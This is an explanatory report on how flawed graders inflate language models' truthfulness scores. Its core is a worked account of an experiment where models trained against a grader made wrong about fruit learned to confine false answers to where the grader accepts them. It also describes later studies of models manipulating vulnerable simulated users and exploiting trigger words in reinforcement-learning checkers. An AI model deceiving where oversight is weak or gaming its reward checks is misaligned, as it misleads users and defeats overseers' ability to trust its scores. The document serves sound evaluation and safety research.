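# Why a flawed grader can score larger language models as more truthful when their true accuracy is the same

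## How a graded score can differ from true accuracy

Developers of language models publish scores for how often their models' answers are true. A grader, which may be another language model, a trained classifier, a test suite or a person, decides whether each answer counts as true. A model's graded score is the share of its answers that the grader accepts, and its true accuracy is the share that are correct by the best available check. The two figures can differ because graders make mistakes.

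Suppose a small model and a large model answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 500 right. The grader accepts 450 of the 500 right answers from each model. It also accepts 50 of the small model's wrong answers and 200 of the large model's. The small model then scores 50% and the large model 65%, so the large model appears more truthful. The small model's score equals its true accuracy even though the grader misjudged 100 of its answers, because the 50 rejected right answers offset the 50 accepted wrong ones. Score inflation, the graded score minus true accuracy, is zero for the small model and 15 percentage points for the large one.

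### Why evaluators use graders

The simplest way to check a written answer is to compare it with a stored one, character by character. This method, called exact match, rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people label 141 short answers to general-knowledge questions as correct or incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the stored one, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two incorrect ones.

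People judge answers better than string matching does, but they are slow and expensive. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, give this as the reason model graders have spread. In *AA-Omniscience*, for example, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to each model they tested. They used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare every answer with a reference answer and label it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. They chose this grader because it agreed with manual grading more closely than the other models they tried.

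Graders differ in the inputs they receive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: pointwise scoring, where the grader rates a single answer; pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two; and reference-guided scoring, where it also receives a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) combines the first and third in one prompt, which has the grader compare one assistant's answer with a reference, correct any mistakes and give a rating from 1 to 10.

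A reference answer makes grading easier because the grader can compare texts without knowing the answer itself. But references sometimes omit correct answers. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's references but that their own annotators judged factually correct. Model graders given only the references scored these answers at an average of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders also given retrieved facts scored them at 0.65 to 0.78. Graders without a reference usually make the opposite error, and Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which such graders gave wrong answers too much credit.

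### The score identity

Four quantities are enough to describe a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. Let p be the model's true accuracy and q its graded score. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the model's correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Out of n answers, n × p are correct, and the grader accepts a share TPR of those. The remaining n × (1 − p) are wrong, and it accepts a share FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by n gives

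q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

In the opening example, TPR is 90% for both models, while FPR is 10% for the small model and 40% for the large one. So q is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 for the small model and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 for the large one.

Notation varies between papers. Many report specificity, or the true-negative rate, which is one minus FPR. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model fails, so a "positive" there is a failure and TPR is one minus the FPR used here. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same equation holds for graders that compare pairs if p is the share of pairs in which people prefer a given model.

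Subtracting p from both sides gives the score inflation:

q − p = (1 − p) × FPR − p × (1 − TPR).

A grader raises a model's score when it accepts wrong answers and lowers it when it rejects right ones. A weak model gives more wrong answers that the grader might accept, so the same grader can overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong one's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its scores are too high for any model below 75% true accuracy and too low for any model above it.

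Graders differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a comparison on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that is right half the time would score about 45% with the rule-based checker and 59% with the language-model checker. The three best graders in *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as graders, also erred more often by accepting wrong answers, which made up roughly 60–65% of their errors. But Gupta and Joshi cite another model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

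For two models with the same true accuracy, subtracting one score from the other leaves

score gap = p × (change in TPR) + (1 − p) × (change in FPR).

If the grader has the same TPR and the same FPR for both models, both terms are zero, so two equally accurate models get the same score apart from sampling error, however bad the grader is. Any difference in FPR is multiplied by (1 − p), so it has less effect when the models are more accurate. A 30-point difference in FPR moves the scores apart by 21 points when both models are right 30% of the time, 15 points when they are right half the time, and 3 points when they are right 90% of the time.

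Constant error rates distort scores more than rankings. When a grader has the same error rates for two models, the gap between their scores is the gap in true accuracy multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This shrinks the gap, but the more accurate model still scores higher as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had eleven language models and two string-matching rules grade nine models on 400 trivia questions. The rule that accepts any answer containing a reference answer agreed with human graders far less often than the best model graders did, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

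In practice, a grader's error rates differ between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B (12 billion parameters) with Qwen 2.5 7B (7 billion) on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A third model, Mistral Large, graded them without an answer key. It read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler could then use the benchmark's answer key to compute true accuracy and both of the grader's error rates.

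| Subject | Graded model | True accuracy | Graded score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 12B | 73.8% | 77.6% | 88.7% | 49.1% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 82.2% | 94.7% | 43.1% |
| Biology | Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Law | Gemma 3 12B | 33.4% | 72.3% | 86.2% | 72.1% |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 69.8% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

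In mathematics, the two models have almost the same true accuracy, but the grader scores the smaller one, Qwen, 4.6 points higher. Most of the gap comes from TPR, the share of correct answers the grader accepts, which is 6 points higher for Qwen and adds about 4.4 points to the gap. FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 6 points lower for Qwen and reduces the gap by about 1.6. These effects add up to less than 4.6 because Fiedler measured the error rates on one third of the questions and the scores on the other two thirds, and because some of the rates are based on few answers. The 95% interval for Gemma's FPR in biology, for example, runs from 51% to 79%. In biology, the grader reverses the models' true order. In law, where both models are wrong about two times in three, the high FPR makes their scores more than double their true accuracy.

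Some of the rejected "correct" answers may not be grader errors in the ordinary sense, because the grader was instructed to reject inaccurate reasoning and a model can choose the right letter through bad reasoning. Whether or not they are errors, these rejections shift the scores, in this case in favour of the smaller model. The identity does not inherently favour larger models.

### Random errors and blind spots

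Whether a grader's TPR and FPR stay constant across models depends on the kind of error it makes. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A grader with only random errors has the same TPR and FPR for every model. With 1,000 answers per model, chance would still produce a gap between the models' scores, with a standard error of about 2 points, but more questions would shrink it.

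A blind spot is a kind of question or answer that the grader systematically gets wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from an assistant that answers from retrieved documents. A user asked what people typically pay to add a second storey to a home. The assistant replied that its three passages did not contain enough information to answer, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A model grader given only the reply found no error in any of three runs. It flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

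Repeating the question did not help because the grader lacked the information it needed. Feng and colleagues point out more generally that averaging repeated runs reduces the fluctuation in a grader's verdicts but not its systematic error. A better grader did not help much in this case either. Kumar and colleagues tested three graders whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold on a larger collection of texts. Without the source material, all three performed close to chance, and the worst grader with the source did better than the best one without it.

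A blind spot can create a score gap even if the grader treats every model alike, because a model's FPR is an average over the kinds of wrong answer that the model happens to give. Thakur and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of one model by type and counted how many of each type the grader GPT-4 Turbo caught. It rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. It rejected only 33.9% of under-specified answers, such as a list of the Tudor monarchs that says "Edward" where the question requires "Edward VI". (A more lenient human might accept that answer too; true accuracy always depends on the standard that the best available check applies.)

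Suppose two models are each right half the time, and a grader with these catch rates accepts 95% of correct answers from both. One model's wrong answers are 10% under-specified and 90% wrong names, which gives an FPR of 8.1% and a graded score of 51.6%. The other model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two types, which gives an FPR of 33.9% and a score of 64.5%. The second model scores nearly 13 points higher only because more of its wrong answers are under-specified. The error mixes are hypothetical, but the catch rates are measured. Researchers have also deliberately created a blind spot by training a grader to be wrong about fruit.

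### Truthfulness and honesty

Many of these scores are labeled "truthfulness", which is easy to confuse with honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if what it believes is true. A model can therefore say something false either by reporting a mistaken belief, which *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls capability failure, or by not reporting what it believes, which the paper calls dishonesty.

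A larger model may score higher on a truthfulness test because it knows more, without being more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally to establish what they believed, then gave them an incentive to say otherwise. Across 27 models, the accuracy of the beliefs rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

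A grader that sees only the answer cannot tell a lie from a mistake. A targeted falsehood is a false answer that a model gives mainly where the grader will accept it. The model may represent the answer as false, or training may have left it with a false belief that matches the grader's, and the score is the same in both cases. Researchers can sometimes tell which is true by reading the model's internal state. Where they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as having no operational definition.

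Truthfulness also differs from answering correctly. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful. A model that always gave this reply would be perfectly truthful but provide no information, so the benchmark also scores informativeness. When a study grades truthfulness in this sense, p is the share of answers that assert nothing false.

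### Three meanings of "larger"

"Larger" usually means having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. People also use it loosely for a model that is better at solving problems. The capability gap is the difference in problem-solving ability between the graded model and its grader. A bigger gap could raise FPR if the stronger model's mistakes are too subtle for the grader to find. Size can also stand in for how well a model learns what the grader rewards. This matters under optimisation against a grader, where developers train a model to raise its graded score. As Gupta and Joshi note, a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one, so this training can shift its wrong answers towards the kinds the grader consistently misses.

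These properties do not always increase together. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and by late 2025 newer models had overtaken it on tests of general ability. But Jackson and colleagues found that it beat several of them, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, on an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

Most studies of graders vary two of three factors at once: parameter count, problem-solving ability, and fit to the grader's errors. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family changes both size and ability. Training one model on a grader's verdicts holds the parameter count fixed, but it can improve both the model's problem-solving and its fit to the grader's errors, so a higher score could come from either or both. Fiedler's pair comes closer to isolating parameter count because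 the two models have similar accuracy, but they come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

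## A grader trained to be wrong about fruit

Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, trained a grader to judge answers about fruit backwards, accepting false ones and rejecting true ones, and to judge all other answers normally. They then trained language models of several sizes to score well with this grader, and compared its scores with those of a second grader that had no such fault. Because they knew the first grader was trained to be wrong about fruit, they could check whether the models gave their false answers on that topic.

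The team did this work in a summer research programme, AI Safety Hub Labs, and published it in November 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The strongest model they trained was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so the results are dated, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model.

### The questions and the two graders

The ordinary questions come from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each entry has a short passage, a question about it, an answer, and a label marking the answer true or false. In a typical entry, the passage says that Emma was eight when she moved to the United States, and the question is how old she was. Hofstätter and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to remove questions that could not be answered from the passage. They then had GPT-4 write new entries about fruit in the same format. One passage says that cherries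 are in the rose family, and the question is which family the cherry tree belongs to.

They chose fruit for two reasons. MultiRC has almost no questions about it, so the new topic barely overlaps with the old ones. Language models also learn mostly accurate information about fruit from their original training text, which contains no common conspiracy theories about it. If a model says something false about fruit after this training, the training is more likely to be the cause than an old misconception.

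Both graders started as copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The team trained the "clean" grader on the correct labels. They trained the other on the same labels, except that they flipped the label of every fruit entry.

### Training models to satisfy the flipped grader

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and several smaller open models from the GPT-Neo family, including versions with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. It used two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were answers that the flipped grader counts as true, which are correct answers to ordinary questions and wrong answers to fruit questions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn a higher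 reward. The reward was the probability the flipped grader assigned to the answer being true.

Fruit questions made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training data. The total stayed between about 2,400 and 2,700 examples, so adding fruit questions meant removing ordinary ones. In supervised training, the 25% mix had about 610 fruit examples and 1,840 ordinary ones, while the 75% mix had about 1,950 and 650.

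Both graders then marked each trained model's answers to about 2,800 test questions, half of them about fruit. Some questions in the first test set closely resembled training questions because GPT-4 had written many near-identical fruit entries. The team therefore wrote a new list of fruit questions by hand, had GPT-4 expand them into full entries, and ran the tests again. They kept the old training set, so the models still saw similar examples several times.

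One team member checked 200 of the new entries, half with true answers and half with false ones. At least 95% of the labels in each half were correct. But in 17% of the entries with false answers, the passage did not clearly settle the question, so for some test questions even a careful human could not be sure whether a model's answer was true.

### How the scores moved

The flipped grader's scores tended to peak for models trained on 50% or 75% fruit and to drop at 100%. The team expected the drop because even the flipped grader gives higher scores to true answers on ordinary questions, and a model trained only on fruit has no way to learn this.

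Models trained only on fruit gave false answers to most fruit questions and most ordinary ones. The clean grader rated 14.83% of Llama 2 7B's answers truthful, and 13.32% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Half the test questions were ordinary, so GPT-3.5 Turbo answered at most 26.64% of those truthfully, even if all its answers about fruit were false. Training on fruit alone had therefore made the models answer questions on other topics falsely too.

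The team undid part of this by adding two worked examples with true answers to the prompt before each question. One was about a bank's acquisitions and the other about a hooded figure in a story. Llama 2 7B's truthfulness rose from 14.83% to 47.65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 13.32% to 26.55%. Truthfulness improved even on fruit questions, although neither example mentions fruit. The models were therefore able to find the right answer to many of the questions they had answered falsely. The effect seemed smaller in larger models.

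The larger model's graded score also depended less on the share of fruit questions in training. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, trained with reinforcement learning, scored much higher at 75% fruit than at 25%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same at 25, 50 and 75%. Any lead GPT-3.5 Turbo had at 25% would have shrunk at 75%, so the apparent advantage of size depends on how often the grader's error comes up in training. Even the 25% setting included many fruit questions, about 600.

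The result most relevant to score inflation is that larger models were better at confining their false answers to fruit questions, where the flipped grader would accept them. To measure this, Hofstätter and colleagues subtracted each model's rate of false answers on other questions from its rate on fruit questions, using the clean grader's verdicts for both. A model that is wrong equally often on both kinds gets zero, and larger models had higher values. The value changed little between 25% and 75% fruit for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, but changed more for the smaller models.

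### Why targeting raises the score at the same true accuracy

Simple algebra shows what this does to a graded score. Let a be the share of ordinary questions that a model answers truthfully, and b the share of fruit questions. Half the test is about fruit, so true accuracy is

p = (a + b)/2.

Now suppose that the flipped grader has no faults except the planted one. It accepts every true answer and no false answer on ordinary questions, and does exactly the reverse on fruit. This is an idealisation, since a real 7-billion-parameter grader also makes other mistakes. Its score for the model is then

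q = (a + (1 − b))/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

True accuracy depends on the sum of a and b, and the graded score depends on their difference. A model can therefore raise its score without changing its true accuracy by moving its false answers from ordinary questions to questions about fruit. The table gives five made-up models, with the flipped grader's TPR and FPR for each.

| Hypothetical model | a (ordinary) | b (fruit) | True accuracy | Graded score | TPR | FPR |
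|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Some targeting | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Strong targeting | 95% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Truthful almost everywhere | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False almost everywhere | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first three models are all truthful half the time, and their scores range from 50% to 95% only because they differ in which questions they answer correctly. The model with strong targeting gives 95% of its right answers on ordinary questions, where the grader accepts right answers, and 95% of its wrong answers on questions about fruit, where the grader accepts wrong ones.

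The last two rows help explain why graded scores peaked in the middle of the range. Only a mixture of fruit and ordinary questions teaches a model to treat the two differently. A model trained with no fruit should be about as truthful on fruit as on anything else, like the fourth model. A model trained only on fruit ends up closer to the fifth. The difference between a and b is small in both cases, so both score near 50%, even though the fourth model is almost always right and the fifth is almost always wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 100% fruit had a measured truthfulness of 13.32%, which caps its idealised score at about 63%.

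Ordinary random errors weaken the effect without removing it. If the flipped grader also gives the opposite of its usual verdict on a random share e of all answers, the score becomes

q = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(a − b)/2.

With e at 10%, the strongly targeting model scores 86% and the untargeted one still scores 50%.

### What the size comparison leaves open

A higher targeting value implies a more inflated score only when the models being compared have the same true accuracy. Score inflation is q − p = 1/2 − b, which does not depend on a. Suppose a small model is truthful on 60% of ordinary questions and 10% of fruit questions, and a large model on 90% and 10%. The large model has a higher targeting value (80 points against 50) and a higher score (90% against 75%). But its true accuracy is also higher (50% against 35%), and both scores are inflated by 40 points. The large model's targeting value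 is higher only because it is more truthful on ordinary questions. To show that size adds inflation, one would need either b for each model or pairs of models with the same true accuracy. The post plots graded score against truthfulness for all its models but does not match them by true accuracy.

"True" accuracy in the experiment is also a graded score. The clean grader is a 7-billion-parameter model, and the text of the post gives no error rate for it. If it were wrong about a random 10% of answers, the 13.32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo would correspond to a real figure of about 4%. Errors that depend on the model being graded would distort the comparison more. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a stronger model than either grader, so both may have marked some of its wrong answers to ordinary questions as true. Comparing the two graders reveals the inflation from the planted error but misses any inflation from errors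 they share.

The models also differ in ways other than size. The GPT-Neo models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo come from three developers, who used different training text. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow instructions, and had not published its number of parameters. The training method may differ too. Hofstätter and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for open models from Hugging Face, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is not one of them. Their main example of larger models needing less fruit compares GPT-Neo 2.7B with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it probably also compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. Comparisons within the GPT-Neo family avoid most of these problems but cover a narrow range of small models.

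The planted error is much bigger and tidier than most real ones, because the grader was wrong about an entire topic that made up half the test. If fruit makes up a share f of the test, the idealised inflation is f × (1 − 2b), which can reach 50 points when f is one half but cannot exceed 5 points when f is 5%. A real grader that was wrong about a narrow topic would distort scores much less, unless many of the questions people ask were about that topic.

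Being wrong about a whole topic is also an easy pattern to learn, and larger models may not have the same advantage with errors that follow no simple rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained large models to imitate the labels of smaller ones and found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how easy the mistakes are to imitate. The fruit grader's mistakes can be described in one sentence, while a small model's natural mistakes are scattered over many kinds of question. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at learning the patterns in a grader's errors but copy fewer of its haphazard ones.

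### Did the models lie?

A model can give a false answer about fruit without lying. Hofstätter and colleagues start from an earlier definition by their co-author Ward, in which an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent does not believe. To apply this definition to a language model, they need evidence of what the model believes other than its answer. They define belief purely by the model's behaviour.

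A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. A statement is an accepted belief if the model acts as though it has observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the opposite. In the reading task, the passage takes the place of an observation, so the test is to ask a question, such as whether John's car is blue, then change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

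| Answer when the passage says the car is blue | Answer when the passage says it is not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Honest: stated and accepted belief agree |
| Yes | Yes | Unknown: the passage makes no difference |
| No | No | Unknown: the passage makes no difference |
| No | Yes | Lying: stated and accepted belief disagree |

In the last row, the model contradicts both passages, so it must be using each passage to work out which answer would be false. If it had instead learned that the car was red, it would give that answer whatever the passage said.

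The team found many cases of this kind among the models trained on fruit, including one as small as GPT-Neo 1.3B, and had the impression that larger models did it more. They describe this evidence as anecdotal and give no counts. Their example from GPT-3.5 Turbo is also muddled. Given a passage stating that apples have low potassium, the model contradicted it by answering that they have high potassium. In the second half of the test, the passage stated that apples have high potassium, but the question also changed, to whether they have low potassium. The model answered "No", which agrees with the passage, then added that apples are a poor source of potassium, which contradicts it.

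Even a clear result could have another explanation. Because the training favoured false answers to fruit questions, a model may have learned to give the opposite of whatever a passage says about fruit. A few lines of code could do the same for simple yes-or-no questions, and few people would say that program was lying. The test can show that a model extracts the right information from the passage and then contradicts it. This counts as believing one thing and stating another only if we accept the behavioural definition.

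If the answer stays the same for both passages, the team fall back on revealed beliefs, which they infer from the model's choices. They describe a situation in which the best option depends on the fact in question and see which option the model picks. To find out whether a model believes that bananas have more potassium than apples, for instance, they ask it to choose a snack for a man whose doctor wants him to eat more potassium. This works only if a model reveals the same belief across situations. In a preliminary test with 12 statements and 10 situations for each, models up to the original GPT-3 were no more consistent than chance, while GPT-4 could exceed 90% with extra help such as worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

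GPT-3.5 Turbo gave less consistent results after fruit training. It answered that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green. When asked what to paint with a girl whose favourite colour is yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, which suggests that its error was sincere. But when asked what would add yellow to a still life, it chose the banana, which suggests that calling bananas green was a lie.

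The team also asked each model "Are you sure?" after an answer and forced it to reply yes or no. The smaller models replied more or less at random. When trained without fruit, GPT-3.5 Turbo stood by true answers and withdrew false ones. After training on 100% fruit, it stood by false answers and withdrew true ones on every kind of question, although no training example had included a follow-up. At fruit shares between 0% and 100%, this reversal was more confined to questions about fruit. Standing by a falsehood doesn't necessarily show a commitment to deceive, because a model that had learned only to give wrong answers would also reply "yes", which is the wrong answer to the follow-up.

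Intent is even harder to establish. The team argue that training a model to get "true" verdicts makes it intend to get them, so it is deceiving when it knowingly says something false to get one. They call this argument informal and therefore claim only that the models learned to lie. Smith and Chughtai (2025) similarly distinguish strategic deception, in which a system systematically causes false beliefs to bring about some outcome, from saying things it knows to be false without intending to deceive. The fruit experiment shows that training can teach a model to give false answers that a flawed grader marks as true. It gives some evidence that the models could have answered truthfully, but very little about their intent.

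### Later experiments with newer models

No one appears to have repeated the fruit experiment with newer models, but later studies have tested parts of it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* supports the finding that larger models need fewer bad examples. It covers 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from even minimal exposure to harmful data.

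In newer models, falsehood can also spread beyond the training topic, even when bad examples make up far less than 100% of the data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed misaligned examples into ordinary training data. When these made up 1% of the mix, measured honesty fell by more than 20% in one case, though by only 8% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models' general capabilities did not systematically decline, so a standard ability test would not have exposed the change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that feedback from biased users can also make models more dishonest, even when the training data contains nothing deliberately malicious. Ordinary questions in the training mix helped keep the false answers to one topic in the fruit experiment, but these results suggest that such containment can be incomplete.

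A grader's blind spot can also involve certain people rather than a topic. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. In some runs, only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. A random sample of conversations would contain mostly good behaviour, just as a test with few fruit questions would get mostly true answers.

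Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest later test of whether targeting grows with ability, in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They trained a weak model to recognise which of two replies is harmless, then used its labels to train a stronger model. In some runs they added a conflicting goal, such as a direct reward for preferring the harmful reply. Among the cases that the strong model got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it, they measured the share that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. They counted a model as knowing a case if its confidence passed a threshold, which was 75% in the main experiments. Across models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, this share grew as the capability gap widened.

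This result is in the same direction as the fruit experiment's, but the task was harmlessness, not truthfulness, and the weak model's blind spots were natural gaps in its knowledge. Part of the trend may also be arithmetic. A stronger model knows more cases that the weak model does not, so even random errors would fall among them more often. The measure does not correct for this.

Studies of training against other imperfect graders disagree about the effect of model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found more exploitation of a flawed grader at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion, while *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that scaling up to 32 billion reduced exploitation but did not end it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared two small models and found no consistent effect of size. Hollinsworth,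 Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, simulated a labeller that prefers lies to the truth unless a lie detector flags them. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. The decline was smaller when the detector caught fewer lies.

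## Reinforcement learning against checkers that accept wrong answers

Developers often train a language model on mathematics or programming by having it attempt each problem several times and using an automatic checker to mark the attempts. The checker compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker is a grader, and the average mark it gives is the model's graded score. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one.

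The fruit grader was wrong about a whole topic. Real checkers can have much narrower errors, and a model in training learns some of them but not others.

### How training responds to a wrong verdict

Many RLVR methods compare answers within a group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, the checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and each answer's advantage is

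A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If one of four answers passes, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

During training, a kind of wrong answer tends to spread if the checker accepts it more often than the model's other answers to the same question. Random checker errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, so right answers still earn more reward on average as long as the checker accepts them more often than wrong ones (TPR higher than FPR).

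### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the exact answers, so they could add chosen errors to a perfect checker and still track true accuracy. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. The table shows true accuracy on 500 fresh questions.

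| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
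| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, but accepting wrong answers by a fixed rule lowered it far more. When the checker tolerated near misses, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, so the advantages vanished and training stalled. The models' graded scores were close to 100%, but their true accuracy was 69% or 54%.

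The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a style of answer along with each word. They opened with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python" they wrote something resembling code followed by an arbitrary number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the model's other answers. They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5–15% of the model's answers before training. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

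| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appeared with right answers became more frequent, whether they were common or rare at first, and accuracy stalled at a middling level. A common phrase that appeared with wrong answers eventually led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the sum. A rare phrase that appeared with wrong answers disappeared before it did much harm.

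Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that damage follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. The original paper names both factors but does not multiply them, and the damage in these four runs does not simply follow their product. "To the result" has the largest product but did moderate damage, while "reason step by" has a smaller product and did the most damage.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" made a wrong answer pass only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is probably because the trigger gives more reward only while its pass rate is higher than the model's accuracy on honest attempts. That accuracy is about 20% before training, so even a 50% trigger gives more reward at first,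 but this stops being true once the model gets more than half the sums right.

This result does not hold for every trigger. With "Certainly" and the tolerance for near misses, making the error less reliable reduced the harm without a sharp cut-off. Adding "Certainly" does not prevent a model from solving the sum.

A model also has to produce the trigger by chance before training can reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" during training, so the checker's error had no effect on it. Other triggers are hard to produce reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, its false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%.

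The checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to how accurate the model will be afterward. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, yet OLMo ended up less accurate than when it was trained with the full range.

### Leaky unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in a checker. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass every test for their problem. MBPP+, a later extension, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using the original tests as the checker in one group of runs and the added tests in the other. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang fixed the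 main comparison and its pass mark in advance.

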